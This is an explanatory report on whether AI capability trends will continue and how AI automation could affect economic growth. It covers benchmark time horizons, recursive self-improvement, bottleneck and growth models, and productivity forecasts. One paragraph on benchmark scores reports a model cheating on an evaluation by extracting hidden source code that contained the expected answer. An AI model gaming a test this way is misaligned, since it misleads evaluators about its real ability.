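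Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks on one scale. Its scores have no everyday meaning, unlike a time horizon, but it can draw on a much broader set of tests. By Epoch AI's count, the top score rose about 14 points a year between September 2024 and September 2026. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's horizon at 80% success. At that rate the horizon would double every 4.3 months, close to METR's trend. The agreement is only a rough check, since the rule comes from models that METR had already measured.

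Neither series had levelled off by late 2026, but *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) had forecast earlier that year that they soon would. It fits METR's data with two S-curves, one for basic language models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. It places the midpoint of the first curve just after September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and the midpoint of the second in the near future, with a plateau to follow.

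This forecast uses the envelope argument but assumes no third curve. It fits the past data well, but S-curve fits typically put the midpoint close to the date of the forecast, as Sandberg and colleagues found with oil and epidemics. A few more months of growth are also weak evidence against the forecast, because a slowdown could still begin soon.

Some evidence from inside Anthropic points towards acceleration. METR examined the company's internal data for eleven weeks and reported in November that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, that growth may have been unusually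 slow in the comparison period, and that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Naam argues that much of the gain was Anthropic catching up with its rivals.

### A plateau in ability, or a test without hard tasks

Scores on a test with a fixed set of questions follow an S-curve even if ability rises steadily forever. Suppose an AI starts with a 1% chance of answering each question correctly, and developers multiply its odds of success by ten every year. Its score goes from 1% to 9%, 50%, 91% and 99%. The yearly gains are 8, 41, 41 and 8 percentage points. On a chart of scores, progress seems to take off and then stall, although the odds improved by the same factor every year.

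*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that scores get too close to the maximum to separate good systems from better ones. Researchers then write a harder test, and scores start again near the bottom. In November 2026, the best model scored 12% on one such test, introduced in *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026). A single test therefore rarely provides a long trend, which is why Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* considers METR's common scale an advance.

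To tell a plateau in ability from a saturated test, researchers need tasks that the best systems still fail. If several generations of models fail these tasks at the same rate, ability has probably levelled off, at least for that kind of work. If newer models succeed more often, the old test was too easy.

Long, difficult tasks are hard to supply. Nguyen and Fithian doubt that METR's original method can easily extend beyond tasks that take people about 30 hours. In September 2026, METR (2026) relied on just five difficult tasks to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 before its release.

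A trend on a common scale can also bend without any change in the pace of AI progress. When Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed METR's data, they found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If difficulty rises unusually steeply among tasks that take several days, the time horizon could flatten while models improve as fast as ever.

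Scores can also overstate a model's ability. METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted cheating, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The software around a model also affects its score. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with standard software and 99.9% with a special version, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. A jump of that size between two charts could come entirely from a change of software.

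### What could slow progress, and what could offset it

Developers have improved AI partly by spending far more on computing power. The Centre for Future Generations reports that Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon spent nearly $170 billion on AI in the first three quarters of 2024, 56% more than a year earlier. If their spending kept growing at that rate for ten years, it would reach about $19 trillion a year, or two-thirds of the American economy in 2024. Their plans for 2026 imply an even faster rise. Spending growth must therefore slow within a decade or so, unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

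Electricity may become scarce sooner than money. If a developer wants four times as much compute each year, and chips do 40% more work per unit of electricity each year, its power use must almost triple annually. Five years after building a 100-megawatt data centre, it would need one of about 19,000 megawatts, roughly the output of nineteen large nuclear reactors. Power stations, grid connections and chip factories all take years to build, so a shortage can last even when buyers have plenty of money.

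Slower growth in compute would slow the rise in AI capability without stopping it. If each tenfold increase in compute produces the same gain in capability, and developers need two years instead of one for the next tenfold increase, capability will rise half as fast.

Data may limit some skills much more than others. People have written only so much text, and developers increasingly train models by having them attempt tasks and rewarding success. This works well in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer and developers can easily generate new problems. Newsroom America notes that it is harder where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Capability might therefore level off in work that depends on judgement while continuing to rise in mathematics.

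Governments or companies might also slow the trend deliberately. In 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's chief executive and President Trump opposed it. OpenAI also abandoned its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. Delayed releases would flatten a chart of public models even if companies kept improving their internal ones, so outsiders could mistake a deliberate pause for a technical limit.

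Better algorithms could make up for some of these shortages by getting more capability from the same compute. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, and estimated very tentatively that about 80% of it came from using AI in research. If that's right, AI progress may partly sustain its own pace. But Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

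Even METR's estimate doesn't show that progress could continue without more compute. Anthropic's compute was still growing, though no faster than before, and researchers need compute to test new algorithms. METR saw no evidence that algorithms, compute or data would seriously hold Anthropic back over the following twelve months. But Infobae reports that METR's view of these limits changed several times during the investigation, and that it has little confidence in this conclusion. The conclusion also doesn't cover the following decade, when money and electricity become much tighter constraints.

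### From test results to society

METR's original tasks are much tidier than ordinary jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points to several differences that METR itself lists: a computer scores every task, the AI doesn't have to deal with anyone else, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences.

Naam compares the benchmark with records of AI use at two companies. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after Naam's adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. METR had expected some gap because it times generally skilled programmers, while a specialist who knows the project can be up to ten times faster.

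Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly than benchmark trends between June and October 2026. This may not be a serious problem for forecasts based on the benchmark, because employees choose which tasks to give an AI. If they hand over harder work as the models improve, success rates at any given task length can stay flat while ability rises.

The time horizon may also be a poor guide to AI capability outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite work by Mertens and colleagues, who found that the time a task takes people only weakly predicts AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A ten-hour horizon for code therefore doesn't imply the same horizon for nursing, sales or management.

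Social effects also depend on factors that capability tests don't measure. An employer has to consider how much harm a mistake could do, who is liable for it, and whether checking the work takes longer than doing it. A model that succeeds half the time may be valuable only where its work is quick to check, so the same point on METR's chart could mean rapid change in one occupation and none in another.

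## Growth theory: when automation accelerates growth and when it does not

Economists use growth models to study what would happen to an economy if AI could do most jobs, which capability tests can't show. They assume some level of AI capability and calculate how saving, investment and research would respond. Most of these models predict much faster growth if machines can do everything that people do. Their predictions differ far more if people are still needed for a few tasks.

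### Why growth slows when labour is fixed

The simplest model has two inputs, capital (machines, buildings and software) and labour:

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is TFP. The exponent α is usually about a third, which means that 1% more capital raises output by a third of 1%. Each year people save a share s of output and invest it, while a share δ of the capital wears out. Capital therefore grows at the rate

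s × (Y/K) − δ

Suppose people save 30% of output, each unit of capital yields a third of a unit of output a year, and 5% of capital wears out each year. Capital then grows by 0.3 × 1/3 − 0.05, or 5% a year. This can't last if the workforce and technology stay the same. Doubling the number of machines raises output by only 26% (2^(1/3) = 1.26), because each worker has to run more of them. Output per unit of capital falls by 37%, so saving funds less new capital for each existing unit, while 5% still wears out each year.

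Growth stops when output per unit of capital has fallen by half, to 1/6, because saving is then just enough to replace the capital that wears out. By that point, capital has grown 2.8-fold, but output has risen by only 41%. Real economies keep growing because their technology improves and, in many, the number of workers rises.

### When machines do the work

Suppose machines can now do everything the workers did. Investment can then supply more labour as well as more equipment, so doubling the machines doubles output. Output per unit of capital no longer falls as capital grows, and the economy's growth rate becomes s × (Y/K) − δ. With the same numbers as before, output grows by 5% a year indefinitely, even with no new inventions.

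Growth of 20% a year requires much more productive machines. If 30% of output is saved and invested, each unit of capital yields one unit of output a year, and 10% of capital wears out annually, growth is 0.3 × 1 − 0.10, or 20%. Reaching 30% with the same saving and wear would require a yield of 1.33. Because growth is constant at a given yield, full automation raises the long-run growth rate in this model but doesn't make growth accelerate endlessly, as it would on a hyperbolic path.

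*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) describes this as the case where machines can replicate themselves. Even Moll and Imas, who are sceptical of double-digit growth, get a short-lived growth explosion from a textbook model of the same type, with parameter values that look unremarkable.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how cheap the machines would have to be. Their model includes AI workers and ordinary capital, both of which grow through investment, and technology doesn't improve. Growth exceeds 30% a year if

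c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where c is the cost of an AI system that does as much work as one person. They guess that a human brain performs about 10^15 calculations a second, which would have cost about $15,000 at the hardware prices they used. The economy would then have to save 20% of its output, roughly what Western countries have saved in the past.

The result depends heavily on that cost. If the brain performs ten times as many calculations, which is also a credible estimate, the economy would have to save everything it produced. The result also leaves out robots. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that an advanced industrial robot costs about $100,000, and if every AI worker needed one, the required saving rate would be about 83%. They expect falling hardware prices to lower the required rate. Prices had been halving about every 2.5 years, and at that pace a tenfold fall takes a little over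 eight years.

### Ideas that become harder to find

Growth can accelerate if AI also does the research that improves technology. Economists usually describe research with a semi-endogenous growth model, in which technology improves through research effort, R, but each advance makes the next one harder:

growth rate of A = k R^λ A^(−φ)

Here k is a constant, λ measures how much extra research speeds up progress, and φ measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. For technology to keep growing at a steady rate, research effort has to keep growing too. Technology then grows λ/φ times as fast as research effort.

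In 2020 Nicholas Bloom and three other economists found that fields from agriculture to semiconductors had needed more and more research to keep improving at a steady rate. Erdil and Besiroglu take a value of about 0.32 for λ/φ in the American economy from that study. At that value, technology grows by about 1% a year if research effort grows by 3% a year. If research effort stops growing, technological growth gradually falls towards zero.

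AI researchers could restore the feedback that the demographic transition broke, because extra output would pay for more of them. Suppose that doubling capital multiplies output by 2^β while technology stays the same. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth keeps accelerating if

β + λ/φ > 1

With λ/φ at 0.32, β has to exceed 0.68 for growth to accelerate. If twice as many machines make twice as much, β is 1, and doubling both capital and research effort eventually multiplies output by 2^1.32, or 2.5. Because output more than doubles, the next doubling of inputs takes less time. If shortages of land or energy cut β to 0.6, the same doubling multiplies output by only 1.9, and growth slows.

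Erdil and Besiroglu consider this the strongest kind of argument for explosive growth, partly because the result would hold even if β were well below 1. Tom Davidson's 2021 report on explosive growth for Open Philanthropy relied on the same feedback. Erdil and Besiroglu report that Davidson put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30% if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to several research fields in which progress in one speeds up progress in others. Better software might help engineers design chips, for example, and better chips let software researchers run more experiments. Higher output also funds more research in every field. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

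In one simulation, AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and output still becomes infinite within six years. The simulation assumes that AI has already taken over all software research, so the six years don't start from today.

### Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration

AI development may already contain a feedback loop of this kind. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which help researchers find still better algorithms. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether this loop is strong enough for progress to accelerate without more staff or computing power. Progress accelerates if a 1% improvement in algorithms eventually leads to a further improvement of more than 1%, but if the further improvement is less than 1%, each round adds less than the one before and the acceleration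 fades.

They measure the strength of the loop by multiplying three quantities:

- The return to research, which is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set this to 1.
- The proportional rise in research effort for each extra point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. This is the most uncertain number.
- The rise in the index when algorithms become more efficient. They estimate this at 6.5 points for each unit of efficiency on the natural-log scale.

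The product exceeds 1 if each index point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or 15%. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure from a period when Anthropic's models gained 16 points. It was unclear at the start of that period whether AI made engineers any faster, but by the end Anthropic's staff reported that it made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that is about 9% per point, which gives the loop a strength of 0.56.

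With a loop of that strength, AI would still more than double the effect of extra staff or computing power. An outside improvement of 1% leads to a further 0.56%, then 0.31%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. But progress would slow if staff and computing power stopped growing.

Both the 15% and the 9% could easily be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold. If so, with the same growth in research effort, the loop would need only 7% per point, and the 9% would already be enough. But they think the fourfold productivity gain is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would imply 2–4% per point. Faster engineers also speed up only part of the research.

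Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), called the calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They expect each extra point of capability to become more useful to researchers as models improve. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) instead bases its condition for an explosion on how quickly AI is taking over research tasks, a rate researchers can already observe.

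### Why a research explosion might stop

A loop that becomes strong enough to accelerate may not stay that strong. Cunningham and colleagues give an example in which training a model has two necessary steps. If the steps cost the same and AI makes one almost free, the total cost falls by almost half, then stops falling until AI also improves the other step. Some steps also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed on that chip.

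Better algorithms may also be useful only with more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If T is fixed at 100, capability rises with A until A reaches 100, then stays at 10,000 however much the algorithms improve.

An acceleration might also be limited to AI research and other work that a computer can check. AI algorithms would then improve faster and faster, but economic growth might not speed up. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, although methods discovered during it might eventually help with other work.

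Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, identifies another limit, which is that some research steps must happen in sequence. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, then build and test them. The standard research equation omits this constraint, so in it enough researchers can achieve any rate of progress. Extra researchers may also duplicate each other's work. A second team that discovers the same algorithm adds nothing new, whereas a second factory that makes the same car still adds to the number of cars.

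Research can therefore use more workers only as fast as people find better ways to divide and coordinate the work. If coordination improves as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual prediction of explosive growth still holds. If coordination improves more slowly than that but faster than technology as a whole, the explosion is slower. If it improves only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise forever.

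AI agents doing research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers, because each new copy can start with everything the others know. Trammell therefore expects a large one-time gain in coordination, but nobody knows how quickly it would improve afterwards. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and measuring when extra agents stop helping.

### How bottlenecks limit output

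A bottleneck limits output when people can't easily replace one task with another. Suppose half of all tasks become ten times as productive, while the workers and machines on the other half stay where they are. Output is then multiplied by

(½ × 10^ρ + ½)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is 1, the formula becomes 10^½.

| Elasticity between tasks | Half of tasks become ten times as productive | Half of tasks become infinitely productive |
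| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect substitutes | 5.5 times the output | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 times | No limit |
| ½ | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | No change | No change |

A bakery that always needs one hour of oven time for each hour of kneading uses its inputs in fixed proportions. If the baker gets a machine that kneads ten times as fast, the bakery can't make more bread unless the baker also buys more ovens.

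The table assumes that nobody changes jobs. If people left the automated tasks, twice as many could work on each remaining task, and the limit at an elasticity of one half would rise from 2 to 4. Erdil and Besiroglu use this effect in another of their arguments for explosive growth. At that elasticity, if AI can do all but a share f of tasks, output eventually rises by a factor of 1/f², or a hundredfold if 10% of tasks are left to people.

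This would be a level effect, but an economy growing by 30% a year would take about 18 years to complete it. Erdil and Besiroglu also consider a less favourable case, in which people keep 25% of tasks and the elasticity is one third. Output would then rise eightfold, or 11% a year over twenty years. They treat this as their weakest argument. It assumes an almost unlimited supply of AI workers, but they estimated that all the world's computing hardware at the time could run at most 100 million.

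The 1/f² rule also shows why growth might come very late. Suppose AI takes over 1% of the original tasks every year, and people move freely to the tasks that remain.

| Tasks already automated | Output (start = 1) | Growth over the next year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 2% |
| 50% | 4 | 4% |
| 80% | 25 | 11% |
| 90% | 100 | 23% |
| 95% | 400 | 56% |

Growth averages only 2.8% over the first fifty years, although automation proceeds at a constant pace. An observer in year 50 might reasonably conclude that AI had been a disappointment. If automation stopped at 90%, growth would drop from more than 20% to zero, and output would level off at 100 times its starting value. Whether output explodes or plateaus therefore depends on whether AI can do the last few tasks.

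### The case for a slow acceleration

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, show how growth could remain steady even with nearly complete automation. They build on the economist William Baumol's observation that when some products become much cheaper to make, spending shifts towards the products that don't. The parts of the economy that improve slowly then determine its growth rate. In their model, the same effect can prevent explosive growth when AI automates research.

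*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates how strong this effect has been. It finds that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. Most of the benefit came from moving more tasks to the faster-improving machines. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, their TFP growth from then to 2023 would have been 87% lower.

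Jones and Tonetti then project automation forward. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation in American business, growth accelerates to only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060. Even that explosion is slow to arrive, because machines must first take over every task that limits output.

Jones and Tonetti's historical measurement is shaky. They asked ChatGPT to work out which tasks firms had automated in each year, a step they call "heroic", and their results are preliminary. Their model also assumes a fixed set of tasks and treats new inventions as better ways to do them, so a tractor is a new way to till soil. This assumption may understate growth if people gain a lot from entirely new products.

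The elasticity of substitution between tasks is also hard to measure. Erdil and Besiroglu use published estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity between capital and labour in the United States. But Jones and Tonetti show that this overall elasticity differs from the elasticity between tasks, because firms can respond to higher wages by giving a task to a machine. The elasticity between tasks may well be lower, in which case bottlenecks would be more severe than those estimates imply.

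Bottlenecks also vary between fields of research. Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how tightly the remaining tasks limit progress. AI might therefore transform software design while clinical trials still slow cancer research.

Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks quickly enough. Erdil and Besiroglu think 30 or 40 years is about the longest plausible gap between AI first accelerating growth and AI automating the whole economy. They argue that, with a gap that short, AI would automate the last and most valuable tasks soon enough to produce very rapid growth.

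### Land, energy and regulation

Physical limits must eventually stop economic growth, but Erdil and Besiroglu argue that they are too distant to prevent a period of explosive growth. They estimate that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from the sun as people use. Towns and cities cover 1.5% of habitable land. Even without efficiency gains, an economy growing by 30% a year could expand for 16 years before it had built on all habitable land, and for 26 years before it used all that sunlight. People would presumably object long before either point, since they also need farmland and forests.

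How fast an economy can build may limit its growth more than how much space it has. China's catch-up growth only briefly reached about 15% a year, and explosive growth would require the whole world to build at twice that rate. No country has done this, but Erdil and Besiroglu think it is feasible because AI would help with the construction.

Governments could also prevent rapid growth by restricting AI. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that restrictions would hold for decades, because AI would offer enormous economic and military advantages. They compare restricting AI to nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. They also point to England's bans on exporting machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers, which were meant to keep its industrial technology at home. People smuggled out machines and blueprints from the 1780s, and Parliament had repealed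 the bans by the 1840s. This example shows that a country struggles to keep a technology from others. It is weaker evidence about whether a country can restrict a technology within its own borders, as many have done with nuclear power.

AI could also remain too unreliable to work without supervision. Erdil and Besiroglu treat this as another bottleneck, because AI can't fully take over any task that needs a human supervisor. They judge each of these obstacles unlikely to prevent explosive growth. But they warn against multiplying the probabilities, because several obstacles depend on the same unknown elasticity.

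### Which models level off, and why

Whether growth lasts in these models depends mainly on which input stays scarce.

| What stays scarce | What levels off | What would restart growth or acceleration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workers, while technology stands still | Output | Machines that can do the workers' jobs |
| Tasks that only people can do | Output, after a large rise | Automating those tasks, or making people better at them |
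| New ideas, while research effort is constant | Technology's growth rate, which falls towards zero | A growing number of human or AI researchers |
| Ways to coordinate parallel research | The growth rate, at a higher level than before | Faster improvement in coordination |
| Compute for training, if better algorithms need it | AI capability | More chips and electricity |
| Land and energy | Output | Greater efficiency or new supplies |

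Several of these can happen one after another. AI might remove the shortage of researchers and cause a burst of growth that lasts until a shortage of electricity halts it.

Epoch AI's GATE model, published in 2025, combines several of these mechanisms. In the model, investment in compute increases the share of tasks AI can do, which raises output and pays for more compute. Investment is also more expensive when it happens very rapidly. The developers recommend using GATE to explore how different assumptions interact, and caution against treating its numbers as precise forecasts.

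Wages don't necessarily rise with output. In a 2024 paper, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled an economy where machines take over increasingly complex tasks. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) summarises their scenarios as rising, stagnating or collapsing wages. If there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, wages can keep rising. If machines eventually master every task, wages collapse even though output continues to grow. Wages can also fall earlier if automation outpaces investment, because displaced workers crowd into the remaining jobs, a shift that raises output in the bottleneck model.

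### Conditions for double-digit growth within fifteen years

Moll and Imas argue that models with explosive growth rely on five assumptions that would all have to hold:

- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People continue to spend heavily on the things that AI automates.
- Someone can buy the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
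- AI automates research, which makes technology improve explosively.

Automation's effect on economic growth depends partly on how people divide their spending, because statisticians weight each product's growth by its share of spending. If output of AI-made products grows by 50% a year and people spend half their money on them, these products add about 25 percentage points to economic growth. If they become so cheap that people spend only a tenth of their money on them, they add 5 percentage points. Moll and Imas expect people to keep spending on messy jobs that are hard to automate, on services where they value human contact, and on goods that need scarce materials.

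Not every model needs the assumption about research. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, AI workers produce growth above 30% without technological progress, provided they are cheap enough. Moll and Imas have a much stronger case on the speed of automation, since explosive growth before 2041 would require AI to take over physical work as well as office work by then. They note that even Anthropic's economic model reaches double-digit growth only in its most extreme scenario.

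Moll and Imas consider 4–5% a year a more reasonable baseline for advanced economies over the next 10–15 years, and they have bet against much faster growth in the United States. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100, so they could be right even if Erdil and Besiroglu are right about explosive growth later in the century. Their baseline is well above Jones and Tonetti's historical projection, in which growth is still only 2.5% in 2075.

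One participant in Asterisk's debate warned that economists should trust a model less the further they take it from the conditions it was built to explain. This warning applies especially to models of full automation, because no economy has ever run without human workers. Jones and Tonetti's forecast of slow acceleration has a similar weakness, because they base it on seventy years in which machines replaced people one task at a time. A technology that could learn many tasks at once might not follow that pattern.

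## Adding up AI's effect task by task

The growth models differ mainly in how much work they assume people will keep, which nobody can observe yet. Other economists start from the work people do now, estimate how much AI saves on each task and add up the savings. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) did this for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They report predictions ranging from 0.1 to about 1 percentage point of extra annual growth in labour productivity (output per worker or per hour), and even the top of that range is far from explosive growth.

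### Hulten's theorem

Suppose a company spends 5% of its budget on drafting contracts, and AI makes that work 20% cheaper. The company can then do everything it did before for 1% less (0.05 × 0.20). In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten showed that the same multiplication works for a whole economy:

productivity gain ≈ share of spending on the affected tasks × average cost saving on them

Economists call this Hulten's theorem. Written as a sum over all tasks, it is

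Δ ln TFP ≈ Σ ωᵢaᵢ

The left side is the proportional rise in TFP, ωᵢ is task i's share of total spending, and aᵢ is the proportional fall in that task's cost.

The theorem is useful because it can be applied without knowing how tasks fit together. If contracts become slightly cheaper, people order slightly more of them, but the benefit of the extra orders is a small fraction of an already small saving. The result holds only if the changes are small, prices reflect costs, and doubling every input doubles output.

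### How Acemoglu reaches 0.7%

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used the theorem to estimate AI's effect on American productivity over ten years. The calculation has four inputs:

1. AI could help with tasks that make up 20% of GDP.
2. Firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those tasks within ten years, so AI affects 0.20 × 0.23, or 4.6% of the economy.
3. AI cuts the labour cost of each affected task by 27%.
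4. Labour accounts for 53.5% of the cost of the work concerned, so the total cost of an affected task falls by 0.27 × 0.535, or 14.4%.

Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a TFP gain of 0.66% over the decade, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. The April 2024 draft gave 0.71%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Using a labour share of 57% instead of 53.5% gives 0.71%.

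The inputs are much less certain than two decimal places suggest. The 20% comes from ratings by Eloundou and colleagues of which tasks a language model could help people finish in half the time. They first published these ratings in 2023, when GPT-4 was new. The 23% comes from Svanberg and colleagues, who studied computer vision (software that inspects images). Acemoglu applied their figure to every kind of exposed task, including writing and programming, where the costs of adopting AI are quite different.

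The 27% averages the results of experiments on writing and customer support. Acemoglu argues that such tasks are easy for AI to learn because they have clear measures of success, and that savings will be smaller where good decisions depend heavily on context. Allowing for this lowers his estimate of the ten-year gain to less than 0.53%. But AI has improved a lot since those experiments, so 27% could be too low even for some of the harder tasks.

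### The same formula with different inputs

In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) applied Acemoglu's formula using inputs from their own reading of the research and got a gain ten times as large as his. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two sets of inputs. The last column below shows how Acemoglu's 0.66% changes as one input after another is replaced.

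| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Ten-year TFP gain after the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 4.3% |
| Average saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 6.4% |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 6.8% |

A gain of 6.8% over ten years is about 0.7 percentage points a year. Exposure accounts for nearly half of the gap between the two papers' estimates on a logarithmic scale, and the share of tasks worth automating accounts for another third. Experiments that time people working with and without AI inform only the estimate of the saving, which differs between the papers by a factor of 1.5, so more such experiments would do little to settle the disagreement.

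None of Aghion and Bunel's inputs is extreme, yet together they turn a negligible effect into one that would noticeably raise growth in a rich country. The result is this sensitive because the inputs are multiplied together. If each of three inputs could plausibly be twice as high or half as high, the highest result is 64 times the lowest.

Aghion and Bunel also made an estimate that doesn't use tasks. They assumed AI would raise annual productivity growth as much as electricity or digital technology did, which gives 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points. That result depends entirely on whether the comparison is a good one.

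### Why published forecasts are hard to compare

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects fourteen forecasts, with headline figures from 0.07% to 30% a year. Much of that spread arises because they measure different things. The 30% is the total annual growth of world output by 2035 in Epoch AI's GATE model, whereas Acemoglu's 0.07% is an addition to annual American TFP growth. Ege Erdil, the GATE paper's lead author, doesn't personally expect 30% growth in the United States over the next ten years.

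Even the modest forecasts use different measures. TFP growth leaves out the extra investment that higher productivity encourages. If AI makes a factory more productive, its owner has a reason to buy more machines, which also raise output. When investment has fully adjusted, output rises by roughly the TFP gain divided by the labour share. With a labour share of 60%, Acemoglu's 0.66% TFP gain becomes about 1.1% more output.

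The following estimates come from Cunningham's summaries, apart from the Acemoglu figure and the Aghion–Bunel figure, which match the MIT comparison.

| Forecast | Extra growth (points a year) | What the figure measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | American TFP |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025 | 0.15 | American productivity and GDP |
| International Monetary Fund (IMF), 2025 | 0.2 | European productivity |
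| OECD, 2024 | 0.25–0.6 | American TFP |
| Aghion and Bunel, task formula | 0.68 | TFP |
| OECD, 2025 | 0.4–1.3 | Labour productivity in highly exposed countries such as the United States and Britain |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 1.5 | American labour productivity, over ten years after widespread adoption |

The OECD economists add two effects to the basic calculation. If AI makes accounting cheaper, every industry that buys accounting services saves money, which raises the total gain. But spending may then shift towards industries where AI helps less, which reduces the gain, as in the bottleneck models. In 2024 they estimated a gain of 0.25–0.6 points for TFP, or 0.4–0.9 points for labour productivity once investment responds. In 2025 they extended the method to the rest of the G7 and found gains up to 50% smaller in several countries, because these countries have less finance and information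 technology and may adopt AI more slowly.

These forecasts are not fully independent, because several rely on the same estimates. Acemoglu, the IMF and Penn Wharton, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, all use the 23% from the computer vision study, so an error in that figure would skew all three in the same direction. The Bank for International Settlements relied partly on Goldman Sachs' estimate when it assumed 1.5 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, and calculated that GDP would be almost 30% higher after ten years. Because that calculation assumes the 1.5 points, it provides no further evidence for them.

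Jonathan Haskel, an economist at Imperial College London, offers a better check by extrapolating from investment in software, data and research instead of listing tasks. His central estimate is as much as 1 percentage point of extra labour productivity growth a year in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe, according to MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute that announced a talk on the work. This is consistent with the OECD's range and well above Acemoglu's estimate. Haskel still assumes that AI's contribution will follow from how software investment has grown and paid off so far.

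### Why Penn Wharton's effect peaks in 2032

Most of these forecasts give one average for the decade. Penn Wharton's forecast also gives yearly figures, with AI's contribution to productivity growth peaking at 0.2 percentage points in 2032. By 2035, productivity is 1.5% higher than it would have been without AI, and the gap grows to nearly 3% by 2055 and 3.7% by 2075. AI's contribution to growth therefore averages about 0.07 points a year between 2035 and 2055, and half that over the following twenty years.

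According to Cunningham's summary, Penn Wharton counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its tasks, which is true of 42% of jobs. It multiplies that share by 23% to estimate that AI is likely to affect about 10% of GDP, which could rise to 15% within two decades. It forecasts that labour savings will grow from about 25% to 40%. It expects adoption to follow the pattern of earlier technologies, with 40–50% of workers using AI by the end of the first decade.

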